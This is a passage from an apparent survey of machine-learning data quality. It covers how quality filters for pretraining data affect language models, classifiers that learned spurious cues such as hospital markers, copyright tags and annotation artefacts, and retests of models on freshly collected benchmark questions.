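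Gao speculates that Goodhart's law is the cause and proposes regressional failure, in which selecting for a high score also selects for errors that happen to raise it. The loss of books during filtering suggests that the errors were more systematic and depended on the kind of page. The filter gave low scores to whole kinds of text because they were rare in its reference set.

The value of a page also depends on what else is in the training set. In the theorems described earlier, each item has a fixed target value, but a model probably learns more from one of its first thousand pages of fiction than from its millionth page of news. A filter can therefore make a training set worse even if each page it keeps is, judged on its own, as good as the one that page replaced.

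### Filters that improve results

Longpre, Yauney and colleagues (2023), in *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*, found that quality filters improved results on nearly all their tests, even though filtering left less text to train on. They trained models with 1.5 billion parameters on C4, a 2019 web crawl already filtered by some basic rules for well-formed English. They filtered it further with a classifier that had been developed for two Google models and used Wikipedia, books and a few chosen websites as its reference set. They trained each model further on question answering before testing it. The table shows the percentage change in performance compared with training on all of C4.

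| Share of C4 kept | All question-answering tests | Biomedical | Academic | Books |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 91% | +2.5 | +6.1 | +6.4 | −2.2 |
| 84% | +1.0 | +3.7 | −0.3 | −4.0 |
| 73% | +1.2 | +1.8 | +1.0 | −3.5 |
| 46% | +0.7 | +1.7 | +0.8 | −6.7 |
| 73%, with the highest-scoring pages removed | −3.1 | −2.2 | −2.7 | +2.1 |

The results are closer to Gao's than the general conclusion suggests. The mildest filter gave the largest average gain, and stricter filters lost most of that gain. Performance on questions about books fell at every setting, although the classifier rated books among the best text, and it rose when the researchers removed the highest-scoring pages instead. Biomedical and academic text received some of the lowest scores, yet performance on questions in those fields improved the most with filtering. Longpre and colleagues conclude that a single quality score isn't enough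 to predict which abilities will improve.

Some results peaked at the mildest filter setting, but the models' ability to recognise toxic language was still improving when the filter had removed more than half the text. Because stricter filtering also left less training text, the experiment can't show how much of the lost gain was due to the filter's selection and how much to the smaller amount of text.

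The DCLM dataset mentioned earlier complicates the view that strict filtering fails. Its classifier keeps only about a tenth of an already cleaned crawl, yet filtering with it improved the average score in a comparison by Mizrahi, Larsen and colleagues (2025), *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks*. They trained models with 7 billion parameters on 1.4 trillion tokens, with and without filtering by that classifier. The average over ten benchmarks was 63.3 without it and 64.8 with it. More than half of the net gain came from MMLU, which rose from 54.6 to 63.1, while four of the ten scores fell by up to 1.2 points.

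Mizrahi and colleagues also built a filter that ranks pages by their similarity to benchmark questions, using only the benchmarks' training questions. When the filter targeted the ten benchmarks, the model's average score on them rose to 66.5. On 39 other benchmarks, the same model scored 44.2, while the model trained with the DCLM filter scored 46.3. Mizrahi and colleagues call this an example of Goodhart's law, since the ten scores became a worse guide to general ability once the filter targeted them. Developers who improve a filter by repeatedly checking it against the same benchmarks may cause the same problem more slowly.

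### Why one study found gains at strict settings

Nait Saada and colleagues also trained every model on the same amount of text, but accuracy mostly kept rising as their filter became stricter. The amount of text therefore can't explain why their results differ from Gao's. They had enough text to train on at every filter setting, because even a small fraction of their 32-trillion-token crawl exceeds the 8 billion tokens each model trained on.

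The choice of test probably explains part of the difference. Most of their experiments used ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions that was not among Gao's 13 tests. Selection seems to improve scores on ARC-Easy by an unusually large amount. With the benchmark-based filter of Mizrahi and colleagues, a model needed about a tenth of the computation to match unfiltered training on ARC-Easy, but more than half on WinoGrande, a test of language understanding that Gao did use. Mizrahi and colleagues suggest that selection works best when the relevant knowledge is concentrated in particular documents rather than spread across ordinary text.

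The results also depend on the reference set. When Nait Saada and colleagues used a collection of mathematical web pages as the reference, accuracy on ARC-Easy dipped at the strictest settings, probably because the selected pages were too specialised. Strict filtering also made their models worse at predicting most of the reference sets. If they had measured only that loss, they would have reported the same rise and fall as Gao.

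### Stricter filters for smaller budgets

The best setting may also depend on how much computation the developer can afford. Researchers count this in floating-point operations (FLOPs), the basic arithmetic steps of training. Mizrahi and colleagues trained models on the top 3%, 10%, 30% or all of a crawl according to their benchmark-based score. Small budgets favoured the top 3%, and larger ones favoured looser filters. They summarise the trend with the formula

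*F* = 4 × 10⁻⁵ × *C*^0.25,

where *F* is the best percentage to keep and *C* the number of FLOPs. A budget ten thousand times larger calls for keeping ten times as much. No model in this comparison read the same text twice, so the trend doesn't come from running out of pages. Mizrahi and colleagues suggest that larger models can learn from noisy but varied text that small ones can't use.

Taken literally, the formula reaches 100% at about 4 × 10²⁵ FLOPs. But it is based on models that used less than 10²² FLOPs, and the researchers warn that a different curve may fit better near 100%. The trend was also much weaker when they trained a model of fixed size for longer. Nait Saada and colleagues looked for the same relationship and found no clear trend once they allowed for noise. They suspect the disagreement comes from the other group's extrapolation.

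The evidence is firmer when stricter filtering means a model must train on the same data repeatedly. In *Scaling Laws for Data Filtering*, Goyal, Maini and colleagues (2024) trained CLIP models, which learn to match images with captions, on either a pool of 128 million image–caption pairs or the 10% whose captions best fitted the images. After 128 million training examples, the model trained on the filtered set scored 7.5 points higher on average across 18 tests. After about 450 million, when each filtered pair had been used more than 30 times, the model trained on the unfiltered pool overtook it.

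To explain the reversal, Goyal and colleagues assume that the usefulness of an example halves after a certain number of repetitions. In their model, the error after *n* examples is

*a* × *n*^*b* + *d*,

where *b* is negative, and a more negative *b* means more useful data. After *k* repetitions, *b* shrinks to

*b* × (1/2)^(*k*/τ).

Suppose *b* is twice as large for a good pair as for an ordinary one, and τ is eight. After eight repetitions, the good pair is worth the same as a fresh ordinary one, and after sixteen it is worth half as much as the fresh one. In experiments with a different score, keeping the top 10–20% worked best for short training, and keeping the top 40% worked best for long training. The researchers caution that looser filtering may take longer to become the better choice in larger pools, because CLIP learns by comparing examples with one another, and the number of possible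 comparisons grows with the square of the pool size.

Developers usually choose a filter by training small models on differently filtered data and picking the filter whose model does best. The small model's result is a proxy for how the filter will perform in the full-sized run, so the choice can be wrong if the ranking of filters changes with scale.

### No filter at all

*A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto, 2026) concludes that "the best data filter is no data filter" when the goal is the best possible model and computation is unlimited.

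The experiments used a random sample of 670 million tokens from Common Crawl, the public web crawl behind most of these datasets, and filtered it in five ways.

| Filter | Documents it keeps | Share of tokens | Tokens left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop words | Those with at least two common English words such as "the" | 50.4% | 338 million |
| Repetition | Those without too many repeated lines or phrases | 45.3% | 304 million |
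| English | Those that a classifier identifies as English | 28.2% | 189 million |
| RefinedWeb | Those that pass all of the above and similar rules | 13% | 87 million |
| DCLM-Baseline | RefinedWeb documents left after removing duplicates and applying the DCLM classifier | 2.1% | 14 million |

The "unfiltered" set in Mizrahi and colleagues' comparison was a version of RefinedWeb, so it already excluded most of the raw crawl. Their result shows that a quality classifier can improve on text that has already been cleaned, while Mohri and colleagues ask whether to clean the text at all.

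Mohri and colleagues trained models with 15 million to 7 billion parameters, often with many passes over the same text. They measured each model's loss on three collections: C4, the educational pages of FineWeb-Edu, and a set of texts written by a language model. All three are the kind of clean text that filters are meant to produce, so the tests did not obviously favour the raw crawl.

Models with 15 million parameters trained on the raw crawl never caught up with those trained on the four larger filtered sets, and showed no sign of doing so. Models with 330 million or more parameters did worse on the raw crawl at first, but after enough training they did better on it than on any of the five filtered sets. Larger models reached the crossing points earlier. The lowest loss overall, 3.37, came from a model with a billion parameters trained on the raw crawl. Results on three question-answering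 benchmarks were noisier but showed roughly the same trends.

Much of the raw crawl's advantage comes from its size. A run of 10 billion tokens goes through the raw sample about 15 times but through the DCLM-Baseline set about 700 times. To check whether that set was too small, the researchers enlarged it to 100 million tokens, more than the RefinedWeb set contained. The raw crawl still gave better results with a large enough model and enough training, but it had almost seven times as much text. The researchers did not compare equal amounts of raw and filtered text, so a filtered page may still be more useful than a raw one. Their results do show that the discarded pages are useful, and that a large model eventually gains more from training on them than from repeating the filtered ones.

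Gao used 40 GB of text at every filter setting, so strict filtering did harm only through its choice of pages. In the experiments of Mohri and colleagues, by contrast, a filter could have chosen its pages perfectly and still done worse because it kept too few.

#### Adding junk on purpose

Discarded pages may still have some value, so Mohri and colleagues tested whether worse material does too by adding two kinds of junk to the raw sample. The first was random text, made by inventing 10,000 "words" of three to eight random letters and stringing them together. The second was additional crawl documents with their words shuffled, in amounts up to eight times the size of the original sample.

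Adding shuffled documents or random text hurt the smallest model, but the damage shrank as models grew. After about 11 billion training tokens, the 330-million-parameter model did better with all but the largest addition of shuffled documents than with the original sample alone. Random text mostly just became less harmful, though a 20% addition improved results. The researchers attribute this either to the noise discouraging memorisation or to the random text happening to resemble real text.

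The shuffled documents came from pages the model had not otherwise seen, and shuffling leaves some information intact. A shuffled document that mentions "France" and "Paris" still links the two words. The gain therefore shows how much a model can extract from badly damaged text, and doesn't suggest that shuffling makes text better for training.

The one clear weakness of the model trained with shuffled documents was on the first token of each document, where its advantage disappeared. A model needs to see a few words before it can recognise a shuffled document and adjust its predictions. Mohri and colleagues expect this weakness to remain in larger models, though it matters little in ordinary use.

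They use a simple mathematical model to explain why size helps. It treats the training data as several kinds of text that the trained model can tell apart using the input, and it limits the trained model to a certain number of components, called its *rank*. In the simplest case, each kind of text needs one component and has a strength σ that grows with how common it is. A trained model with too few components covers the strongest kinds, and its error is the sum of σ² over the rest.

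Suppose that junk has a strength of 3 and useful text a strength of 2. A model with one component uses it to fit the junk and leaves an error of 4, all of it on the useful text. Either removing the junk or adding a second component reduces this error to 0. This agrees with the finding that small models need filters more than large ones do. The example can explain why junk becomes harmless but not why it would help, because it assumes that learning one kind of text never helps with the other.

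#### From a small sample to the whole crawl

A sample of 670 million tokens is tiny compared with the crawl it came from, so Mohri and colleagues repeated the comparison between raw text and RefinedWeb with samples of up to 10 billion tokens. For a model with a billion parameters, raw text did better than RefinedWeb after about one pass over the smallest sample, three passes over 2 billion tokens and ten passes over 10 billion. Fifteen times as much text required about 150 times as much training before raw text did better. Larger models needed fewer passes, and for a model with 80 million parameters, raw text did better on the smallest sample but did not on the largest.

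They then estimated how much computation would make the raw text the better choice for the full crawl of 240 trillion tokens. One method assumed 600 training tokens per parameter, and the other assumed four passes over the crawl. Both gave about 10³⁰ FLOPs. That is about 2,000 times their cited estimate for the largest existing training runs and ten times their cited forecast for 2030.

The agreement between the two methods is limited support for the estimate, because they imply very different models. Training takes roughly six FLOPs per parameter per token. At exactly 10³⁰ FLOPs, the first method implies about 17 trillion parameters and 40 passes over the crawl, while the second implies about 170 trillion parameters. The target is also 24,000 times the size of the largest sample tested, and some of the crossing points used in the estimate are extrapolations from unfinished comparisons. The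 experiments support the direction of the trend much better than the figure of 10³⁰.

Duplicates could also change the outcome, because a small random sample of the web contains few copies of the same document and the full crawl contains many. Mohri and colleagues don't expect duplicates to reverse their conclusion, but their experiments hardly tested this. *Internal Data Repetition Destroys Language Models* (2026) examined how repeated text can make training less efficient, in models of up to 344 million parameters. If that loss of efficiency persists at larger scales, removing duplicates may remain worthwhile even where using a quality classifier no longer is.

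Mohri and colleagues also note that they tested only one basic model design and left out the later training that turns a language model into an assistant. Their crawl also dates from before 2023, so it probably contains little AI-written text.

### When low-quality text does harm

In these experiments, poor text hurts under two main conditions. The first is a small model or a limited budget. The smallest models did worse with every kind of junk text, and a developer who can train on only a fraction of the crawl gains by choosing that fraction well. Mohri and colleagues expect filtering the full crawl to remain important until budgets are far larger than today's.

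The second condition doesn't depend on size. A large model can separate shuffled or random text from ordinary writing because the two look different, but it can't separate false statements from true ones this way when they look alike. Mohri and colleagues expect that a model trained often enough on the statement that the capital of France is Copenhagen will learn the wrong capital.

They describe this case with a model that answers a question by a weighted vote among similar passages in its training data. Let *p* be the share of the vote for the correct answer before filtering, and let *r* be the rate at which the filter keeps false passages divided by the rate at which it keeps correct ones. After filtering, the correct answer's share is

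*p* / (*p* + (1 − *p*)*r*).

Filtering helps only if *r* is below 1, meaning the filter discards falsehoods at a higher rate than truths. How much text the filter discards has no effect by itself unless it removes every relevant passage.

To estimate how common such falsehoods are, the researchers searched the crawl for documents related to MMLU questions in four subjects and had a language model judge whether each document supported or contradicted the correct answer. Most did neither. In astronomy, an average of 2.03 documents per question supported the correct answer and 0.14 contradicted it. In all four subjects, supporting documents outnumbered contradicting ones by at least 12 to 1. This was a brief check on subjects with rare keywords, so it provides little evidence about popular misconceptions or conspiracy theories, which the crawl also contains.

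The ratio found for astronomy, about 15 correct passages for each false one, makes *p* roughly 94%. A filter that keeps false passages half as often as correct ones would raise *p* to 97%, and one that keeps them twice as often would lower it to 89%. A filter based only on presentation would keep well-written passages at the same rate whether they were correct or false, so *p* would stay at 94% however strict the filter was.

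## Examinations of trained models that relied on the wrong cue

Unless researchers planted the misleading cue themselves, they first have to find which cue a trained model relied on, and an ordinary test set won't reveal it. They can test the model on data from another source, remove part of the input, or calculate which parts of an input affected the answer.

### Pneumonia scans from two hospitals

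The X-ray classifier mentioned at the start, which had learned to recognise hospitals, comes from a study of 158,323 chest scans. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, trained networks on scans from Mount Sinai Hospital, from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), or from both. They used scans from a third hospital system, in Indiana, only for testing.

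They measured performance by the *area under the curve* (AUC), the probability that a model scores a randomly chosen scan with pneumonia higher than a randomly chosen scan without it, so guessing gives 0.5.

| Trained on | Tested on Mount Sinai | Tested on NIH | Tested on both pooled | Tested on Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mount Sinai | 0.802 | 0.717 | 0.862 | 0.756 |
| NIH | 0.695 | 0.750 | 0.773 | 0.725 |
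| Both | 0.805 | 0.733 | 0.931 | 0.815 |

The network trained on scans from both hospitals had an AUC of 0.931 on new scans from the same pool, and much of that score comes from the pool's make-up. Pneumonia appeared in 34.2% of the Mount Sinai scans but only 1.2% of the NIH scans. About 91% of the pool's pneumonia scans came from Mount Sinai, and 80% of the scans without pneumonia came from the NIH. A rule that ignores the image and ranks every Mount Sinai scan above every NIH scan has an AUC midway between those two shares, or about 0.86. Zech and colleagues measured 0.861 for such a rule on their test set.

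The rule cannot rank patients within one hospital because it gives them all the same score. The network trained on the pooled data ranked patients within each hospital about as well as a network trained at that hospital alone. Its large advantage appeared only when the test compared patients across the two hospitals.

The fall from 0.931 to 0.815 in Indiana therefore shows mainly that the first figure was inflated. It doesn't show that pooling made the network worse, because the pooled network scored highest of the three there, although that ranking is uncertain because Indiana had only 39 pneumonia scans.

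To test whether the difference in prevalence was the cause, the researchers varied it artificially. They drew sets of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital, and kept the overall rate of pneumonia at 5%. With equal rates at the two hospitals, the network scored 0.739 on pooled scans from both and 0.732 on scans from Indiana. With a rate of 9.9% at Mount Sinai and 0.1% at the NIH, it scored 0.899 on the pooled scans and 0.641 on those from Indiana. This test, which is close to a planted-feature experiment on real scans, is the study's best evidence that networks use the hospital a scan came from to predict pneumonia.

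Removing the cue would be hard because many parts of a scan identify the hospital it came from. A network trained to name the hospital was right on more than 99.9% of the scans from the two hospitals. It used a metal token that technicians place in the corner of the scan, but the token wasn't necessary. In a sample of 100 NIH scans, an average of 36 of the 49 image regions were each enough to identify the NIH with at least 95% confidence.

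Training at a single hospital doesn't solve the problem either. Another network identified without error whether an image came from Mount Sinai's inpatient wards or its emergency department. The two used scanners from different manufacturers, and pneumonia was more common on the wards (41.1% against 32.8%), so a model could use the department as a cue for pneumonia.

### COVID-19 scans from separate sources

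Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, many developers took scans of infected patients from one source and scans of everybody else from another. Any consistent difference between the two sources predicts the diagnosis perfectly in such a dataset. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) rebuilt one in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*. The scans of infected patients came from a collection of 408 scans, gathered from figures in scientific papers and from websites, and the other scans came from the NIH.

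Networks trained on this data did very well on new scans from the same sources but lost half their predictive performance on scans from hospitals in Spain. The researchers tested two other explanations. The performance gap was just as large for simpler networks, so excess capacity wasn't the cause. The gap also remained when they counted a Spanish scan as positive only if a radiologist had seen signs of COVID-19 in it.

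The researchers then altered the suspected cues directly. X-rays carry a marker that shows which side is left or right, and its style differed between the sources. When the researchers swapped the markers of an infected and an uninfected patient, the predicted odds of COVID-19 rose by a factor of about a million for the uninfected patient and fell by a factor of almost 300 for the infected one. Swapping random patches of the same size almost never had as large an effect. These factors come from a single pair of X-rays, so they show that the marker can dominate a prediction but not how often it does.

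The researchers built a second dataset from more carefully chosen sources, all in the Valencia region of Spain, but networks trained on it also did much worse on scans from outside the dataset. Its infected patients still came from several hospitals and its uninfected patients from a single hospital, over different periods.

Later work looks for cues in the data before anyone trains a diagnostic model. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* uses classifiers that each respond to one property of an image, such as sharpness or contrast. If one of these classifiers can separate infected from uninfected patients, a diagnostic model could use that property as a shortcut. The method found sharpness and contrast cues in COVIDx, an early public collection assembled by computer scientists, but found neither in three collections curated by medical professionals. The method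 can miss shortcuts based on properties that no classifier was built to detect.

In 2025, *A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs* named shortcut learning as a major reason why a review one year into the pandemic had found so few clinically usable models. It warned that shortcut learning isn't limited to COVID-19 or to particular kinds of network. Its pipeline selects a subset of scans for people to check before training.

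### A copyright tag on horse photographs

The best-known case in ordinary photographs comes from *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019), which compared two classifiers on PASCAL VOC 2007, a benchmark of 9,963 photographs. (Clever Hans was a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to the people around it.) One classifier combined hand-designed image features with a simple statistical model. The other was a deep neural network first trained on ImageNet, a much larger collection. They scored almost the same on horses, 80.45 and 81.60 out of 100.

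The researchers computed a *heatmap* for each photograph, which marks the pixels that contributed most to the answer. Their method works backwards through the model and divides its output *f*(*x*) among the pixels, so that the shares *R* add up to the whole:

Σ *R*_p = *f*(*x*).

The heatmaps highlighted the horse and rider for the deep network, but for the older classifier they often highlighted the lower left corner, where about a fifth of the horse photographs had a copyright tag. The people who put the benchmark together had not noticed the tags. When the researchers erased the tag from one horse photograph, the older classifier no longer recognised the horse. When they pasted the tag onto a picture of a sports car, it classified the car as a horse. The deep network's answer hardly changed when they cut the tag out.

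Lapuschkin and colleagues demonstrated this on individual pictures and did not report accuracy on the whole benchmark with the tags removed. Since four-fifths of the horse photographs had no tag, erasing the tags could directly affect only the remaining fifth. The older classifier also used other parts of the scene, such as the hurdles at riding competitions. It recognised boats mainly by the water, and it classified a shipwreck on dry land as an aeroplane.

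The older type of classifier is now obsolete, but the comparison suggests one reason its successors might rely less on such cues. The researchers attribute the deep network's better behaviour partly to its earlier training on ImageNet, where it had learned features for animals such as zebras and sorrel horses. The two models also differed in almost every other respect, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of broader training.

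The deep network also relied on shortcuts. It needed square images, so the researchers had filled out the rectangular ones by repeating the border pixels. For photographs of aeroplanes this usually produced plain blue strips, and the network learned to use them. Changing how the images were filled out strongly affected its answers.

### Judging a sentence without its premise

In *natural language inference*, a model reads two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and decides whether the premise implies the hypothesis (entailment), rules it out (contradiction) or does neither (neutral). The first large dataset for the task, SNLI, has 570,000 pairs. To create them, paid online workers read the caption of a photograph, which served as the premise, and wrote one hypothesis of each kind.

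Judging whether one sentence (the hypothesis) follows from another (the premise) requires reading both. In *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018) trained a simple text classifier on the hypotheses alone, and it still labelled 67.0% of the SNLI test set correctly, compared with 34.3% for always choosing the most common label. On MultiNLI, a later dataset with more varied text, the classifier reached about 53%, compared with about 35% for the most common label.

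The workers had left clues, which the researchers call *annotation artefacts*. Workers could quickly contradict a caption by adding "nobody" or "no", or write something that followed from it by replacing "dog" with "animal". Neutral hypotheses tended to be longer and often added a purpose. The instructions may have encouraged some of these habits, since their example turned "two dogs" running through a field into "animals outdoors". The word "cat" also indicated a contradiction, probably because so many captions described dogs.

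Gururangan and colleagues then split the test questions into easy ones, which the classifier had answered correctly without the premise, and hard ones, which it had answered wrongly. The best of three full models scored 93.4% on the easy SNLI questions and 72.7% on the hard ones. They concluded that such models rely heavily on the artefacts and that the field had overestimated its progress.

The second conclusion is better supported than the first. A model that used only the simple classifier's clues would get every hard question wrong, so the full model's score of 72.7% means it used something else for most of them.

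#### What a successful test without the premise leaves open

Srikanth and Rudinger (2022), in *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*, tested whether a model given both the premise and the hypothesis ignores the premise. They chose questions that a weak model could answer, either from the hypothesis alone or from the words in both sentences without their order. They then rewrote the premise so that the correct label changed. In one example, the hypothesis had a little girl riding her ox in a desert. The original premise placed her in a green field, which contradicts the hypothesis, and the new one placed her on an ox in the Sahara.

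A model that judged by the hypothesis alone would repeat its old answer and be wrong. The full model, RoBERTa, answered about 73% of the 300 rewritten SNLI questions correctly, compared with 91% on the ordinary test set. Its accuracy was lowest, at 42%, where the label changed from neutral to entailment, although each kind of change had only 50 questions. The paper's summary that accuracy was consistently above 70% is not true of that group.

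The model used the premise most of the time but still made errors consistent with the artefacts. If a model succeeds without part of the input, the dataset permits a shortcut, but a model given the full input may not take it.

#### What a failed test leaves open

Testing a model on only part of the input can also miss a shortcut. *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines* (Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber, 2019) describes a version of SNLI in which each hypothesis appears three times, once with each label, and the premise is the name of the label. A model given only the hypothesis can do no better than guess, so the dataset appears sound, but a model given both sentences can score 100% by reading the label from the premise.

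They found a milder version of this in SNLI itself. A classifier that saw only the hypothesis was right 70.1% of the time. Adding the last noun of the premise raised its accuracy to 74.6%, solving 15% of the questions it had previously got wrong. One of these paired the word "camera" with a hypothesis about a crying boy. The correct label was contradiction, because children facing a camera in SNLI captions are usually smiling. A model can't detect this pattern from the hypothesis or the premise alone.

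Feng and colleagues note that a model can answer many questions in VQA, a dataset of questions about images, without seeing the images.

### Artefacts in newer language data

Hypotheses written by language models instead of paid workers still contain artefacts. *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (2024) examined hypotheses written by three LLMs and found that classifiers could again predict the labels without the premise. A classifier trained on one LLM's hypotheses worked much better on those of the other LLMs than on the human-written ones in SNLI, so the LLMs' hypotheses may share patterns that differ from those in people's writing.

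SNLI also remains in use, and its old cues still predict the labels. *Product-of-Experts Training Reduces Dataset Artifacts in Natural Language Inference* (2026) found that the words most typical of a contradiction were "not", "nobody", "no" and "never". The paper's model was trained with less weight on the examples that are easy for a hypothesis-only model. Accuracy on SNLI was only 0.2 points lower without this correction. This small difference is little evidence of how well the correction works, because SNLI's test questions contain the same artefacts, so a model that uses them can still score well.

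A higher score from a stronger model is similarly ambiguous. SWAG is a multiple-choice dataset whose wrong answers were selected to fool several weaker classifiers, some of which saw only part of the input. According to Feng and colleagues, BERT, a much stronger model, then solved the dataset easily with the full input. BERT may have understood the questions better, or it may have found patterns that the weaker classifiers missed.

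### Finding a cue that nobody suspected

Removing the premise works only if somebody suspects that the hypothesis gives away the label. Heatmaps can reveal a cue that nobody suspected, but people have to interpret them. In a 2021 news article from the University of Washington's Allen School, Janizek warned that an X-ray model may appear to behave well on a handful of scans, and that problems become clear only when one looks at many. Lapuschkin and colleagues likewise missed the blue strips in the aeroplane case when they checked heatmaps for all 20 classes by hand. They found the strips only when a program grouped similar heatmaps.

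A heatmap also shows only where a cue is. Some of the COVID-19 heatmaps highlighted the lungs, where the network could have found signs of disease or merely a difference in exposure. Feng and colleagues add that many explanation methods approximate a complex model with a simpler one, and that the two may differ most in the unusual cases that matter.

DeGrave and colleagues also trained a second kind of network to redraw scans of uninfected patients so that they resembled those of infected ones. It changed the lungs in medically plausible ways, but also changed the markers and the brightness of the borders. These changes alone show only how the two collections of scans differ. The researchers then confirmed that the diagnostic networks' predictions changed when the scans were redrawn, which linked the changes to the diagnoses.

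#### Describing the cue in words

Bolaños, Ferrer and Fuentes (2026), in *Uncovering Shortcut Learning in Audio Classifiers by Discovering Recurring Concepts*, automated the interpretation. Their method, published in September 2026, works in four steps:

1. A program silences different parts of a recording, observes how the classifier's output changes and keeps the tenth of the recording that matters most.
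2. Six audio-language models, which accept sound and reply in text, each describe what remains.
3. For each of the six, an LLM reads the descriptions of 30 recordings and picks out five recurring sounds.
4. The method reports a sound if at least three of the six lists include it.

To test the method, they trained classifiers on recordings in which the target sound always came with another sound, such as applause with laughter, and on recordings without the second sound. The table gives the average of the share of target recordings that a classifier recognised and the share of other recordings that it correctly rejected. Guessing gives 0.5.

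| Target and second sound | Trained with second sound, tested with it | Trained with it, tested without it | Trained without it, tested with it | Trained without it, tested without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Applause, laughter | 0.943 | 0.868 | 0.801 | 0.899 |
| Bird, wind | 0.889 | 0.713 | 0.845 | 0.762 |
| Car, male speech | 0.897 | 0.767 | 0.813 | 0.807 |
| Liquid, female speech | 0.847 | 0.579 | 0.829 | 0.829 |
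| Dog, clock | 0.791 | 0.797 | 0.821 | 0.856 |

In the first four pairs, classifiers trained with the second sound did significantly worse without it, and the researchers concluded that these four had learned a shortcut. They attribute the whole fall to the missing sound, but the two tests also used different target recordings. The classifier trained on birds without wind also scored 0.083 higher on the windy recordings, so about half of the 0.176 fall for birds may only mean that those recordings were easier. For applause, the recordings with the second sound seem to have been harder, so the fall probably understates the effect of the shortcut. The result for liquids is the clearest, because the classifier trained without speech scored the same on both tests.

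The method returned laughter, male speech and speaking for three of the four shortcuts. For wind, it returned only a "continuous sound", which a person would have to identify by listening. It did not return a clock as a cue for the dog classifier, which had not learned to use one.

The audio-language models also made mistakes, describing applause as an explosion, a small dog's cry as sneezing, and music that the program had cut short as a "beep". Silencing parts of a recording also can't separate sounds that occur at the same moment, which is a more basic problem. If people laugh while they clap, a description of that moment will mention laughter whichever sound the classifier used. The classifiers trained without the second sound produced no false alarms about it, but their recordings didn't contain it, so the dog and the clock are the only real test for false alarms.

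These audio classifiers were small networks on top of an existing sound model. None of the studies described here compares small and large versions of a current multimodal model, so they don't show whether larger models depend less on such cues. They offer only hints, such as the deep network that ignored the copyright tag and the full model that usually followed a rewritten premise.

### External tests and their limits

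Testing a model at another hospital catches cues that are peculiar to the first hospital but misses those that both share. DeGrave and colleagues found that networks could recognise a patient's sex, and whether the X-rays had passed from front to back or the reverse, about as well on outside scans as on scans like those they were trained on. If either is related to COVID-19 in both places, a model can use it and still pass the external test. The researchers concluded that only a minority of their models' performance came from signs of disease. They measured the half that disappeared in the external test, but inferred how much of the rest came from shortcuts.

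A model that does worse on outside data hasn't necessarily relied on a shortcut. Zech and colleagues point out that outside data may differ in how severe the cases are or how carefully people labelled them, and that a model can do better on outside data if the labels there are cleaner.

### When the cue is real evidence

One objection to this research is that a "spurious" cue can be good evidence. Pneumonia was more common among Mount Sinai's patients, most of whom had portable scans because they were too ill to go to the radiology department. Doctors take such facts into account, and a model that uses them will make better predictions for new patients from the same two hospitals.

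Knowing which hospital a scan came from helps predict whether it is labelled as pneumonia, but it doesn't help a doctor at Mount Sinai decide which patients there have the disease, because the hospital is the same for all of them. The program that labelled Mount Sinai's scans also counted a case as positive when the radiologist's report only mentioned pneumonia as a possibility, so the hospital's higher rate of positive labels reflected looser labelling as well as more disease.

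Some cues are reliable wherever a model is tested but still make it unfit for its purpose. Zech and colleagues describe models for detecting pneumothorax, a collapsed lung, which doctors treat by inserting a tube into the chest. The tube is visible on the scan and is an excellent sign of the condition at any hospital, so a model that relies on it could pass every external test. In an emergency department, that model might miss the patients who have not yet been treated.

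In language data, the cue and the intended skill can be hard to separate. A model of inference should know that a dog is an animal, for example, but the word "animal" also helps predict the label in SNLI. Gururangan and colleagues therefore suggest balancing such words across the labels rather than simply deleting the easy examples. If developers removed every contradiction containing "no", the word would remain in the other two classes and become a new artefact.

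Age is a harder case because it can be a valid and relevant cue. In the Allen School article, DeGrave describes a model that judges from an X-ray that a patient is elderly and infers a higher risk of COVID-19. He says the shortcut isn't wrong in itself, but that doctors would expect the model's answer to reflect disease visible in the scan. A doctor who doesn't know about the shortcut may count the patient's age twice. Suppose the chance of infection is 5% before considering age, and old age triples the odds. The doctor's estimate should be about 14%. If the model's warning rests only on age, and the doctor treats it as new evidence of equal strength, the estimate rises to about 32%.

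## Retests of models on fresh questions

Researchers can check a benchmark score much as they check an X-ray classifier, by testing the same models on new data. They collect new questions by following the recipe that produced the old ones, run the models on both sets and compare. If the two sets are equally hard and a model has no special advantage on the old one, its two scores should match apart from chance. A larger drop can have three causes:

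- **Contamination.** The training data contained the old questions or close variants, so the model may recall answers instead of working them out.
- **Reuse of the test set.** Developers never trained on the questions but chose between many models by their scores on them, so the chosen models suit those particular questions.
- **A difference in difficulty.** The new questions are harder, or different in kind, even though researchers followed the old recipe.

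A model can score lower on fresh questions because contamination or reuse of the old test inflated its earlier score, or because the new questions are harder. A single model's drop isn't enough to identify the cause, so the useful studies compare many models or rule out one of the causes by design.

### Rebuilt image tests

In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) made new test sets for two image benchmarks that researchers had competed on for almost a decade. For CIFAR-10, which has small pictures in ten classes, they drew 2,000 new images from the same collection as the originals. For ImageNet, they took 10,000 photographs from Flickr, uploaded at around the same time as the originals, and had online workers check them under the original instructions. For some of the models, the table gives the percentage of images classified correctly.

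| Benchmark | Model | Old test | New test | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Random features (older method) | 85.6 | 73.1 | 12.5 |
| CIFAR-10 | cuda-convnet | 88.5 | 77.5 | 11.0 |
| CIFAR-10 | Best model | 98.4 | 95.5 | 2.9 |
| ImageNet | Fisher vectors (older method) | 35.1 | 24.1 | 11.0 |
| ImageNet | AlexNet | 56.5 | 44.0 | 12.5 |
| ImageNet | Best model | 82.9 | 72.2 | 10.7 |

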